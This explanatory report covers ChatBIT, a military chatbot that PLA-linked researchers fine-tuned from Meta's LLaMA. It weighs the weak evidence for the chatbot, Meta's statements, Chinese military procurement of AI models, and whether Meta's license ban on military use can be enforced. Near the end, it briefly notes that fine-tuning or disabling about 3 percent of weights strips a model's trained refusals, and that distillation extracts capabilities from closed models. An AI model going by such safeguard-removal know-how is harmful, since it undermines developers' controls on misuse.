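# Meta's response to ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot built on Llama

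## What the researchers built and what Meta said

ChatBIT is a chatbot for military question answering. Six Chinese researchers, two of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces), built it from Llama, a language model that the American company Meta had released to the public. They described it in a journal article in June 2024. The article reached a wide audience on 1 November 2024 through *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a report by Pomfret and Pang for the news agency Reuters. Meta said it had not authorized such use. Three days later, it opened its Llama models to American defense agencies and their contractors.

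### Open weights and fine-tuning

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. It computes each prediction using its weights, which are numbers that the developer adjusts during training to improve the predictions. A model with "13B" in its name has 13 billion weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers, and customers send in questions over the internet. Meta lets anyone download the weights of Llama, its family of language models, for free, but it cannot monitor what happens on other people's hardware. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* centers on this trade-off. The precise term for such a model is "open-weight", but journalists and officials often write "open-source". That can be confusing here because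 ChatBIT's field is open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of material that anyone can read, such as news sites and social media.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialized set of examples. It costs very little compared with building the original model. For example, researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and other universities made the chatbot Vicuna-13B by training Meta's LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the group's own announcement, the training took one day on eight graphics processors and cost about $300. Eight processors running for a day use 192 processor-hours, about one seven-hundredth of the 135,000 that Meta had spent on the base model.

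Meta's terms for its weights, as Pomfret and Pang quoted them, prohibit use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". But people can run the weights just as well without reading the terms.

### The ChatBIT paper

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) appeared in volume 45, issue 3 of *National Defense Technology*, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Lead author Zhang Huaping and two others work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials presumably gave the chatbot its name. A fourth author, Wei Shunping, is at Minzu University, which is also civilian. The other two work at the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's leading research body: Geng Guotong at its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei at its National Innovation Institute of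 Defense Technology. The only funding listed is a grant from Beijing's municipal science foundation. On that evidence, ChatBIT looks like a university project with military co-authors rather than something the PLA ordered for its units, though the involvement of two AMS researchers clearly shows military interest.

Zhang and colleagues set out to solve the problem of hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements. They argued that general-purpose models hallucinated too much to be used directly on military intelligence. They gathered about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the open web, mentioning no classified material, and used them to fine-tune a model they call LLaMA-13B.

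Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, read the full article and cites it in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) when describing a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small matrices added to them. A square matrix with 5,000 rows has 25 million entries. Multiplying a 5,000-by-8 matrix by an 8-by-5,000 matrix produces a correction of the same size from only 80,000 trainable numbers, so a modest laboratory can afford the training.

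Zhang and colleagues tested ChatBIT by putting military questions to it and to Vicuna-13B and scoring both models' answers with BLEU and ROUGE. These automatic measures count the words a machine's answer has in common with a reference answer. BLEU was devised for translation and ROUGE for summaries. Scores usually run from 0 to 100, and ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B on all four variants of the measures.

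| Measure | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | How many of the answer's words, and sequences of up to four words, also occur in the reference; short answers lose points | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words in common with the reference | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of adjacent words in common | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words in the same order in both texts, gaps allowed | 1.59 |

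If a reference answer is 100 words long, and Vicuna's reply contains 30 of those words while ChatBIT's contains 33, ChatBIT leads by three points on the simplest form of ROUGE-1, which measures only how much of the reference a reply covers. The three extra words might be the name of the right weapon or just "of", "the" and "and". The abstract gives only the differences between the scores, not the scores themselves, and a three-point lead means more when scores are around 10 than around 60.

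Word overlap also doesn't track truth very well. Suppose the reference answer is "The frigate carries eight anti-ship missiles". The false answer "The frigate carries sixteen anti-ship missiles" reproduces five of the six words and three of the five adjacent pairs, for a ROUGE-1 of 83 and a ROUGE-2 of 60. The correct answer "It has eight of them" reproduces only one word and no pairs, for scores of 17 and 0.

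This is a known weakness of the method. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared three people's judgments of 200 answers to factual questions with those of two automatic methods. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human judges, ROUGE scored 0.14 and a language model acting as judge scored 0.72. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. Still, *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) also treats BLEU and ROUGE as poor guides to whether people find a text truthful. Accuracy was the purpose of the ChatBIT project, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from their scores that the model gives "more accurate and reliable information", but the scores cannot support that conclusion.

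ChatBIT's lead may simply reflect a match in style. Fine-tuning teaches a model the style of its examples, including answer length and stock phrases. If the reference answers came from the same collection as the training records, as is common in such work, ChatBIT would have gained some overlap with them just by matching their style.

Cheung relays two of the article's examples, which are some evidence that ChatBIT outperformed Vicuna. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT accurately described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave a more in-depth answer than Vicuna about the "combat power contribution rate", a Chinese concept for rating weapons systems. But the developers chose which examples to print, and Vicuna was a weak model to compare against. It had been trained on ChatGPT users' general conversations, it was more than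 a year old by June 2024, and LMSYS had warned from the start that it might get facts wrong.

There is no public evidence that any PLA unit has used ChatBIT. The researchers argued, in Cheung's paraphrase, that the results showed ChatBIT was ready for deployment in military question answering, situational analysis and operational support. They also hoped to extend it later to "strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making". Pomfret and Pang found nothing in the article about whether the model had entered service, and could not confirm its capabilities. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, draws on PLA patents and purchasing records as well as journals. It covers ChatBIT as a piece of research. Haver also describes three likely purchases of generative AI for intelligence work,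 but ChatBIT is not named in any of them. Haver adds that people who build such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

### The 90 percent figure

The common claim that ChatBIT performs at 90 percent of the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 misapplies a figure for another chatbot, Vicuna, which was compared with ChatGPT, not GPT-4. In March 2023 LMSYS collected answers to 80 questions from several chatbots and had GPT-4 grade them out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 in total, 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS described the exercise as "fun and non-scientific".

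By November 2024, coverage of ChatBIT was using GPT-4, which had graded Vicuna's test, as a benchmark. Cheung wrote that Vicuna had allegedly achieved roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as "ChatGPT-4". Both were describing ChatBIT's rival, but readers could easily attribute the figure to ChatBIT. The two results can't be combined to compare ChatBIT with GPT-4, because Vicuna's test used general questions and a language model's grades, while ChatBIT's used military questions and word counts. A small lead on the second test doesn't show how ChatBIT would score on the first.

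### Which Llama it was

Accounts differ on whether ChatBIT was built on LLaMA, which Meta released for non-commercial research in February 2023, or Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 with permission for commercial use. Much of the confusion arises because both families include a version with 13 billion weights.

Zhang and colleagues wrote "LLaMA-13B" in both the Chinese and English abstracts. Meta's researchers used the same name, with the same capitals, in *LLaMA* (2023), their paper on the first Llama family. The earliest version of the Reuters story instead described the model as "Llama 2 13B", released in February 2023. No model fits that description, because Touvron, Martin and colleagues did not introduce the second family until July, in *Llama 2* (2023).

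Reuters seems to have noticed the error, and it corrected its text. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Pakistani newspaper's copy of the story from 1 November, omits the date and leaves a clause unfinished. It says the researchers used "an earlier Llama 2 13B large language model (LLM) that Meta", followed by a comma. The Japan Times (2024) printed much the same fragment a day later. Pakistan Today has another version, which removes the 2 and describes "an earlier Llama 13B" model "from Meta". Reuters probably made the change within the day, because SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024), last updated on the afternoon of 1 November in the United States, cites Reuters for a model from the first Llama release. The copy in Pakistan Today carries no notice of a correction, and newspapers that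 had already printed the older wording had no obvious reason to revisit it.

Cheung calls the base model a version of Llama 2 but gives three details that fit the first LLaMA: it was trained on one trillion tokens (word fragments), beat the older GPT-3 on various tests and appeared in Meta's paper of February 2023. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, according to *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024), a review of language models. Just Security calls the base model "Llama 1", and Haver, working from the article itself, calls it "Llama 13B". *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, still named Llama-2-13b in July 2025.

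ChatBIT was almost certainly built on the first LLaMA. Its developers' own wording is stronger evidence than a news report that the publisher later changed, though the developers may have used the old name loosely for the newer model.

### 1 November 2024

Pomfret and Pang's story focused on the ChatBIT article and briefly covered other Chinese papers on using Llama for electronic warfare and police work. Cheung published his analysis the same day and told Reuters that this was the first "substantial evidence" that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. John Supple, a Pentagon spokesman, said that open-source models had benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep monitoring competitors' capabilities.

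Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said in a telephone interview that any use of Meta's models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta added that it took measures to prevent misuse, but the published story included no examples. The phrase "any use" let Montgomery condemn the practice without confirming that these researchers had done it. Citing the policy is a little odd if ChatBIT was built on the first LLaMA, because the Acceptable Use Policy, Meta's list of forbidden uses, became part of the license only with Llama 2.

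Within hours the story included another statement, in which an unnamed Meta spokesperson called the "alleged role" of a single outdated model irrelevant to the competition with China. Meta also said that day that the PLA had no permission to use its models.

Neither China's Defence Ministry nor any of the six researchers or their institutions replied to Reuters, so almost everything public about ChatBIT still comes from the researchers' own paper.

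## Whether Llama gave China's military anything that mattered

Llama probably saved the ChatBIT team some time and money, but the PLA could have had much the same chatbot without it. Chinese developers had released their own open-weight models before the ChatBIT article appeared, and the PLA has since tried to buy systems that run on them. Meta was broadly right that ChatBIT mattered little, though it defended the point badly in November 2024.

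### Meta's defense

Meta's spokesperson said ChatBIT was irrelevant because China was "already investing more than a trillion dollars" to overtake the United States in AI. The statement, as Pomfret and Pang quoted it, gives no source or time period for that figure. National spending is also weak evidence of which models a military institute could obtain in 2023.

The low cost of the base model is a better argument. Vicuna's developers paid about $1.56 per processor-hour. At that price, the 135,000 hours Meta used to train LLaMA-13B would cost roughly $210,000. Salaries, failed experiments and collecting a trillion tokens of text would add a great deal, but a large military could afford the total, so Meta mainly gave away skill and time.

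Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. She was right about the difference in scale. If the records averaged 500 tokens each, they would hold 50 million tokens, one twenty-thousandth of what Meta used to train LLaMA-13B. But Pineau was comparing fine-tuning data with the data for building a model from scratch, which the ChatBIT team didn't need to do because it started with a model Meta had already trained. A fine-tuning set of 100,000 records is ordinary, and Vicuna's developers fine-tuned their chatbot with fewer.

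Pineau also questioned what the researchers had achieved "in terms of different capabilities". That doubt is better founded, because ChatBIT's word-overlap scores are weak evidence of accuracy.

Meta added that the United States must embrace open innovation. Just Security made a fuller case, arguing that training a leading model costs so much that most countries and companies will build on someone else's, and that the country supplying those models gains a security advantage. China is competing to be that supplier, it argued, so limits on American open models would give China much of the market. They would also leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers to choose from.

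Just Security dismissed the first Llama as "ancient by AI standards" and noted that some Chinese models ranked among the world's top ten on a popular leaderboard. That description fit November 2024, but ChatBIT's researchers must have chosen their base model before June 2024, possibly long before, when the first Llama was much closer to the best model anyone could download.

William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar" because its best scientists collaborate too much with their American counterparts. His center had counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general AI. Hannas was discussing what the United States could prevent, not how much the PLA gained.

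### The security critics' case

Cheung's best evidence is the number of separate institutions working with Llama. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state defense conglomerate, used Llama 2 in a simulation of radar jamming in air combat. Llama 2 set the overall strategy, while agents that learn by trial and error handled the moment-to-moment adjustments. The combination raised the agents' reward scores by about 25 to 31 percent.

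A reward score counts the points that a simulation's designers award for behavior they want, so the percentage depends on how they set up the scoring. A rise from 100 to 125 points is a 25 percent gain, but if every run began with 100 extra points, the same improvement would be 12.5 percent. Nobody can convert such a figure into a number of aircraft saved. Cheung also mentions no trial of another language model in the same role, so the gain may not be due to Llama in particular.

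Researchers at an institute under NORINCO, a state arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises. In other papers, researchers considered Llama for police work such as summarizing reports and sorting incidents, including in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province. None of these papers shows a system in service. One of Cheung's headings describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for policing and electronic warfare, but the text beneath it covers only studies and simulations.

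The critics have a case even without a fielded system. Open weights let a military run a model on an isolated network, so secret questions stay on that network. Cheung notes that PLA experts want small models for frontline equipment with little computing power. A 13-billion-weight model takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or 6.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per weight, which a good laptop can hold. American controls on advanced chips would hardly affect that kind of use. The benefit would also grow if the PLA kept adopting Meta's releases as they improved. In July 2024, Meta described Llama 3.1 as a rival to the best closed models.

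Cheung went further and concluded that adaptations of Llama were "improving the country's national defense capabilities", which the papers do not establish. Politicians then exaggerated the claim. The House Select Committee on China described ChatBIT in a press release of 8 November (*Moolenaar*, 2024) as a platform supporting the PLA with real-time intelligence and military decision-making. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said China was using American innovation "to tip the global balance of power". Both were responding to Cheung's article, which contains no evidence that the PLA was using ChatBIT.

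### The ENFORCE Act

Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the episode to promote the ENFORCE Act, a bill he had introduced six months earlier. According to Just Security, he said the bill was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands".

The bill concerned the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that approves or refuses exports with both civilian and military uses. The bureau could already block sales of advanced chips, but McCaul argued that it lacked clear authority over AI systems. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), the bill would have allowed, but not required, the bureau to control exports of certain AI systems.

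It is unclear whether those controls would have covered Llama. Just Security warned that the bill could effectively prohibit American developers from releasing open-weight models, presumably because a developer can't license exports country by country when anyone can download the file. McCaul had told his committee the opposite in May, promising controls on closed systems "without stifling U.S. innovation or affecting open-source models" in remarks published as *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). If he was right, the bill would not have covered Llama, and ChatBIT was a strange argument for it. In any case, no export rule in 2024 could have recalled weights that people had been copying since early 2023.

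The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024. Open States, a website that tracks legislation, lists no floor vote or other action after that, so the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The research company Kharon reported that McCaul was still recommending it at a House hearing a few months later.

### The models the PLA turned to

Later evidence shows that Llama was one of many models used in Chinese military research and that Chinese models were prominent in purchasing. Haver concluded in June 2025 that the PLA and China's defense industry had very likely built intelligence tools from foreign and domestic models. More recent purchasing records come from a joint investigation by two House committees, which the news agency IANS covered in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company, Qwen is Alibaba's family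 of models, and ChatGLM and GLM come from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

| Date | Organization and purpose | Models named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | PLA's National University of Defense Technology: patent application on processing satellite images | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B | Haver |
| October 2024 | NORINCO institute: patent application for a military intelligence model | ChatGLM | Haver |
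| October 2024 | Chinese military: purchase notice for an office network | GLM | IANS |
| December 2024 | AMS: patent application on Chinese news briefs from English websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan | Haver |
| January 2026 | Chinese military: servers for a command system | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| July 2026 | Chinese military: purchase notice for a cyber training facility | DeepSeek | IANS |

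The first inventor on the December 2024 patent application was Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's two military co-authors. The application, which came six months after the ChatBIT article, listed Llama beside three Chinese models and BLOOM, an open model from the international BigScience project. This suggests that any of them might have served, although patent applicants often list alternatives simply to broaden their claims.

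By late May 2025, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and defense industry purchasing records, the earliest from February. Some were repeat mentions of the same documents, but DeepSeek still appeared far more often than ChatGLM or Qwen. The July 2026 notice was for a model that could support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in cyber training. Such notices record what the military wanted to buy, and the House committees identified no live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. Haver thought it unclear how extensively or successfully the PLA would integrate generative AI into its intelligence work.

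### What the PLA would have lacked without Llama

In November 2023, seven months before the ChatBIT article, the Chinese defense contractor DataExa released a promotional video for Tianji, a military model with a chatbot similar to ChatBIT. Footage of the interface indicates that this intelligence chatbot ran on ChatGLM, according to Haver, although DataExa's development platform also included Llama and BLOOM. DataExa had an obvious interest in overselling Tianji, but the video still makes it hard to argue that building a Chinese military chatbot required Llama.

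Llama was also weaker in Chinese than a Chinese base model would probably have been. According to Cheung, Chinese researchers complained that it had been trained on too little Chinese text to handle the nuances of the language. Without Llama, the ChatBIT team might have lost some months, or started from a model that was worse in some respects but better at Chinese.

The published test compared ChatBIT with Vicuna, which was also built on LLaMA, so it can show what the military records added but not what Llama added. A more useful experiment would be to fine-tune a Chinese model of the same age and similar size on the same 100,000 records, then have military specialists grade both chatbots' answers for accuracy without knowing which was which. Close scores would mean Llama was replaceable. A large gap would support the critics, particularly if PLA records also showed that a unit relied on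 a Llama-based tool before good Chinese alternatives arrived. Outsiders are unlikely to see such records.

Llama may also have helped the PLA indirectly. If Chinese companies learned from Meta's models while developing their own, the PLA's alternatives to Llama would have been weaker or arrived later without it. This is the hardest part of the critics' case to rule out, because researchers would need detailed accounts from the Chinese developers of what they borrowed and how much time it saved them.

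### Copying from closed models

Keeping Llama's weights private would not have cut the PLA off from American AI. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defense. They used distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), a summary of the same Reuters story, says the evidence came from more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including material from the Jamestown Foundation. The smaller models can run locally, so a military can build a private system without ever having the original model's weights.

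Closed models still give their owners some control. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and a company that notices suspicious queries can close the account.

The US government now treats distillation as a much larger problem than ChatBIT. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. But two people familiar with Chinese developers, cited by Reuters (November 2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, called distillation one factor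 among several. If the committees are right, a PLA unit that adopts DeepSeek is benefiting indirectly from closed American models, and probably far more than the ChatBIT team benefited from LLaMA-13B.

### Zuckerberg's case for open models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued again for open models in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on the company's website on 10 August 2026. He expects open models to account for a large share of the world's AI use and wants the United States and its allies to supply the best ones. He opposes restrictions on foreign open models but would keep export controls on chips. He also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and said the United States could not lead in open models if it restricted its own use of the technique.

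Meta has a commercial interest in this. In *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI...* (2026), a story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press noted that the company has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fortune (2026) reported that critics found Zuckerberg's essay self-serving, although one of them, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed that open-source AI was important.

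Parts of the essay are hard to reconcile with Meta's position in 2024. Zuckerberg wrote that competitors copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". By that reasoning, Meta could call a model from early 2023 irrelevant in late 2024, but it couldn't say the same of a leading model on the day of its release. The open model Meta released that August, Muse Glimmer, was consistent with this reasoning because it was a lightweight model that runs on a personal computer.

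Zuckerberg argues that misuse can be countered because defenders will have more computing power than attackers and so will get more out of the same models. That may well hold against criminals, but the argument is weaker against the PLA, which has a state's resources. Chip controls could limit the PLA's computing power, but a model the size of ChatBIT needs very little.

China has meanwhile pulled ahead in the open-model market. The House Homeland Security Committee found in November 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that the United States had no competitive alternative at the price and performance buyers wanted. Just Security had predicted that restrictions on American releases would cause this, but it happened without the ENFORCE Act. Meta itself had pulled back from open releases, which Zuckerberg's essay promised to "resume".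 An American ban on open weights would now deny the PLA little, because the PLA can download stronger models from Chinese companies.

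## Whether Meta could enforce the ban on military use

Meta had no realistic way to enforce its ban on military use against the ChatBIT team. The ban's wording was clear enough, but Meta's legal claims would have been weak, the researchers were in China, and Meta can't disable a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. The ban probably works better on companies that want to avoid a lawsuit from Meta in an American court.

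### What the licenses forbade

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* covered the first model family. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) covered the second and incorporated the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*.

| | First LLaMA | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Non-commercial research only | Research and commercial use |
| Military use | No "military purposes" | No use related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" |
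| Export rules | No breach of export or sanctions law; no users on government restricted-party lists | No work subject to US arms export rules (ITAR); users must obey trade laws |
| After a breach | License ends automatically | Meta may end the license, and the user must then delete the model |
| Passing on copies | Must include the license | Must include the license |
| Courts | San Mateo County, California | California |

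The team almost certainly used the first LLaMA. If so, the policy Molly Montgomery cited did not apply, but Montgomery was still right that Meta had not authorized the work. ChatBIT arguably met the first license's requirement of non-commercial research, but the license also banned use for "military purposes", which a chatbot for military intelligence with two AMS researchers among its authors plainly served. The ban extended to derivative works, so it covered fine-tuned models too.

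The wording of the first license is better for Meta than that of the Llama 2 policy. That policy lists military use under activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals", so a defendant could argue that a chatbot answering questions about an American laboratory presents no such risk. The more natural reading is that Meta counted all military use as dangerous, but a defendant couldn't make this argument under the first license.

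Automatic termination sounds severe, but it ends only a legal permission. The model keeps working.

### Copyright in the weights

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) examines the claims a developer could bring under US law against someone who broke its terms. Peter Henderson teaches computer science at Princeton and Mark Lemley teaches law at Stanford.

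Copyright would be Meta's best way to enforce the ban, because it binds everyone, including people who never agreed to a license. Software companies often enforce their licenses by setting conditions on the permission to copy, so that a user who breaks one infringes the copyright. Meta's first LLaMA license worked this way, granting permission under "Meta's copyright interests" and ending it on any breach.

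Henderson and Lemley doubt that Meta has any copyright in Llama's weights to license. US copyright requires a human author, and an automated process sets a model's weights. Meta's engineers chose the training data and methods, but nobody decided that a particular weight should be 0.1 rather than 1.2. The Copyright Office has compared a person who prompts an AI system to a client instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think developers have no more control over individual weights than that person has over the system's output. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

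Meta could answer that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read that either. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from a program people wrote, whereas the weights are not.

Claiming copyright in the training data would not help Meta much, since AI companies generally don't own it. Meta would also be reluctant to argue that the weights contain copies of that data, because authors suing AI companies make the same argument. The software that comes with a model probably has copyright protection, but users can run the weights with other software.

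Henderson and Lemley offer all this as a prediction, since nobody had yet brought a test case. They analyze US law, but a claim over copying done in China might well depend on Chinese law instead.

### Whether there was a contract

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta wrote in its first license that anyone who clicks "I Accept" or simply uses the software agrees to the terms. American courts generally enforce terms that users have clicked to accept. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, does not enforce terms that a company merely posts on its site.

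Meta could have sued the ChatBIT team for breach of contract if the team got LLaMA from Meta and accepted the license, but probably not if it downloaded a copy that someone else had uploaded. Both licenses required people to include the terms with any copy they shared, but people regularly upload models with the terms altered or missing. Meta would then have a claim against the uploader, not the person who downloaded the copy.

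Meta has already lost a case on a similar point. In January 2024 a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that the data company Bright Data had broken the terms of Facebook and Instagram by scraping public posts. The terms did not cover the scraping because Bright Data could reach the posts without logging in.

Even with a valid contract, Meta's damages would be hard to calculate because it gave the model away. A California judge could order the researchers to stop, but would have no practical way to check whether a military institute in Beijing had complied.

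### When copyright law overrides a contract

Federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Breach of contract is a state-law claim, so a court might not enforce Meta's license even against a user who had accepted it. The reasoning is that a company shouldn't be able to use standard terms to regain control over material that Congress left free to copy.

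Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that an agreement between two parties differs enough from a copyright to remain enforceable, and many courts have followed it. But in 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court treated the claim as an attempt to control copying.

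In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, rejected a similar claim by the social media company X over scraped posts. Alsup wrote that X would "entrench its own private copyright system". The first LLaMA license requires Meta to sue in San Mateo County, which is in Alsup's district, but other judges there need not follow his ruling.

Courts are more likely to enforce the military-use ban than some of Meta's other terms. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be least likely to enforce anticompetitive terms, such as the Llama 2 clause against using the model or its output to improve other language models. Those terms restrict the copying of material that probably has no copyright, and they may also conflict with antitrust law. "Responsible use" terms, such as the military ban, forbid harmful uses, so a court could more easily see them as something other than an attempt to get copyright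 protection through a contract. Judges would also have policy reasons to enforce them. Henderson and Lemley think the terms most likely to be enforced are narrow, specific and have little to do with copying.

A ban on military use looks fairly strong by that test, though "military purposes" is broad. Preemption was probably a smaller obstacle for Meta than showing that it had a contract with the ChatBIT team. Henderson and Lemley illustrate the argument with an imaginary group that runs a disinformation campaign through ChatGPT. OpenAI would have a much easier case than Meta, because that group is inside the United States and uses OpenAI's own service.

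### Digital locks and hacking

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It gives Meta little help, because weights probably aren't copyrighted works and nobody needs to break a lock to use files that Meta hands out. Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals, but the Copyright Office doesn't consider this breaking a lock.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer system don't violate the act merely by using that access in a forbidden way. The ChatBIT team faced even less risk under the act, because fine-tuning and running the model did not involve Meta's computers.

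### Why developers have not sued

When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, they knew of no AI developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, even where the misuse was obvious. Developers had suspended accounts. OpenAI, for example, banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. But suspending accounts works only for models that developers run themselves. Meta's public comments on ChatBIT in November 2024 mentioned no action against the researchers.

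The risk of setting a precedent is a more likely reason than cost, since these are some of the world's largest companies. AI companies train their models on material scraped from other people's websites, often against those sites' terms. If Meta won a ruling that made such terms easier to enforce, website owners could use it against Meta. But a ruling that made them harder to enforce could also hurt Meta, which wants to stop others from scraping Facebook and Instagram.

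### The leak of the first LLaMA

Meta at first limited access to LLaMA, inviting researchers to apply for the weights in February 2023. About a week later, in early March, someone posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent. Torrents let users copy a file directly from one another's computers, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies, but according to Henderson and Lemley it gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests.

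Meta lost control of the first Llama model even though it had chosen who could have it and given them a strict license. Llama 2 was even easier to obtain. Meta asks people who request it through the official page for their contact information, but this doesn't cover copies obtained elsewhere.

Building the ban into the model would be difficult too. Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse some harmful requests, and Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that the risks this training targeted closely matched those in Meta's Acceptable Use Policy. The examples the paper quotes include terrorism, self-harm and unqualified medical advice, but not ordinary military work. A model can't distinguish a Chinese officer's question about the US Army Research Laboratory from an American student's.

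A model's refusals are also easy to remove. Henderson and Lemley cite research that did so by disabling just 3 percent of a model's weights. Other researchers are trying to make open models harder to modify for harmful purposes. Such protections might stop a casual user but are much less likely to stop a state laboratory with time and computing power.

### "Paper tigers"

Cheung called Meta's restrictions "paper tigers" that could not hold the PLA accountable. Later that November, Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* argued that the Acceptable Use Policy had "no teeth" because Meta had released the weights.

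Meta (2024) had conceded much of this in March, eight months before the Reuters story, in answers to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that was studying open-weight models. Meta thought malicious states were likely to use such models. It said that "determined, well-resourced, and capable actors" could overcome any technical means it knew of for regaining control over released weights. When the agency asked which security, legal or other measures could reliably limit what people did with a model, Meta referred back to its previous answer, which contained no legal measure.

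Elsewhere in the submission, Meta relied on its license as evidence of responsible release, writing that "we prohibit a range of harmful uses via our commercial license". It cited the Acceptable Use Policy again when the agency asked about risks to fairness in areas such as health care and criminal justice.

Meta did not claim the license was enough by itself, and it also described testing before release and Llama Guard, a free tool that filters a model's inputs and outputs. But an army has no reason to install a filter that would block its own work. Cheung was right about the PLA, and Meta's reply to Reuters in November made the policy sound more useful than Meta's submission had.

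### Export rules

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly instead of relying on company terms. The nearest equivalent for a foreign military is export control, but US export rules largely exempt published software. The Commerce Department treats most unclassified software as "published" once the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Openly released weights have benefited from that exemption.

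In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the export of some model weights. It covered only closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so it would not have applied to Llama, whose weights are open. LLaMA-13B was also about 1,300 times below the threshold, since its training took about 7.8 × 10^22 operations by the usual estimate of six per weight per training token. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. American companies, including Meta, have continued to release open models.

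The first LLaMA license went further by barring anyone on a government restricted-party list from downloading or using the model, whether or not export law required it. But this was still only a license term, and Meta would have had the same trouble enforcing it.

### What the ban can still do

Terms of use can influence companies even if a court might not enforce them. Henderson and Lemley note that a business may choose to comply rather than fight a long lawsuit that it would probably win. They have also seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. Such a threat would matter to a company with American customers and assets, but it would hardly matter to China's Academy of Military Science.

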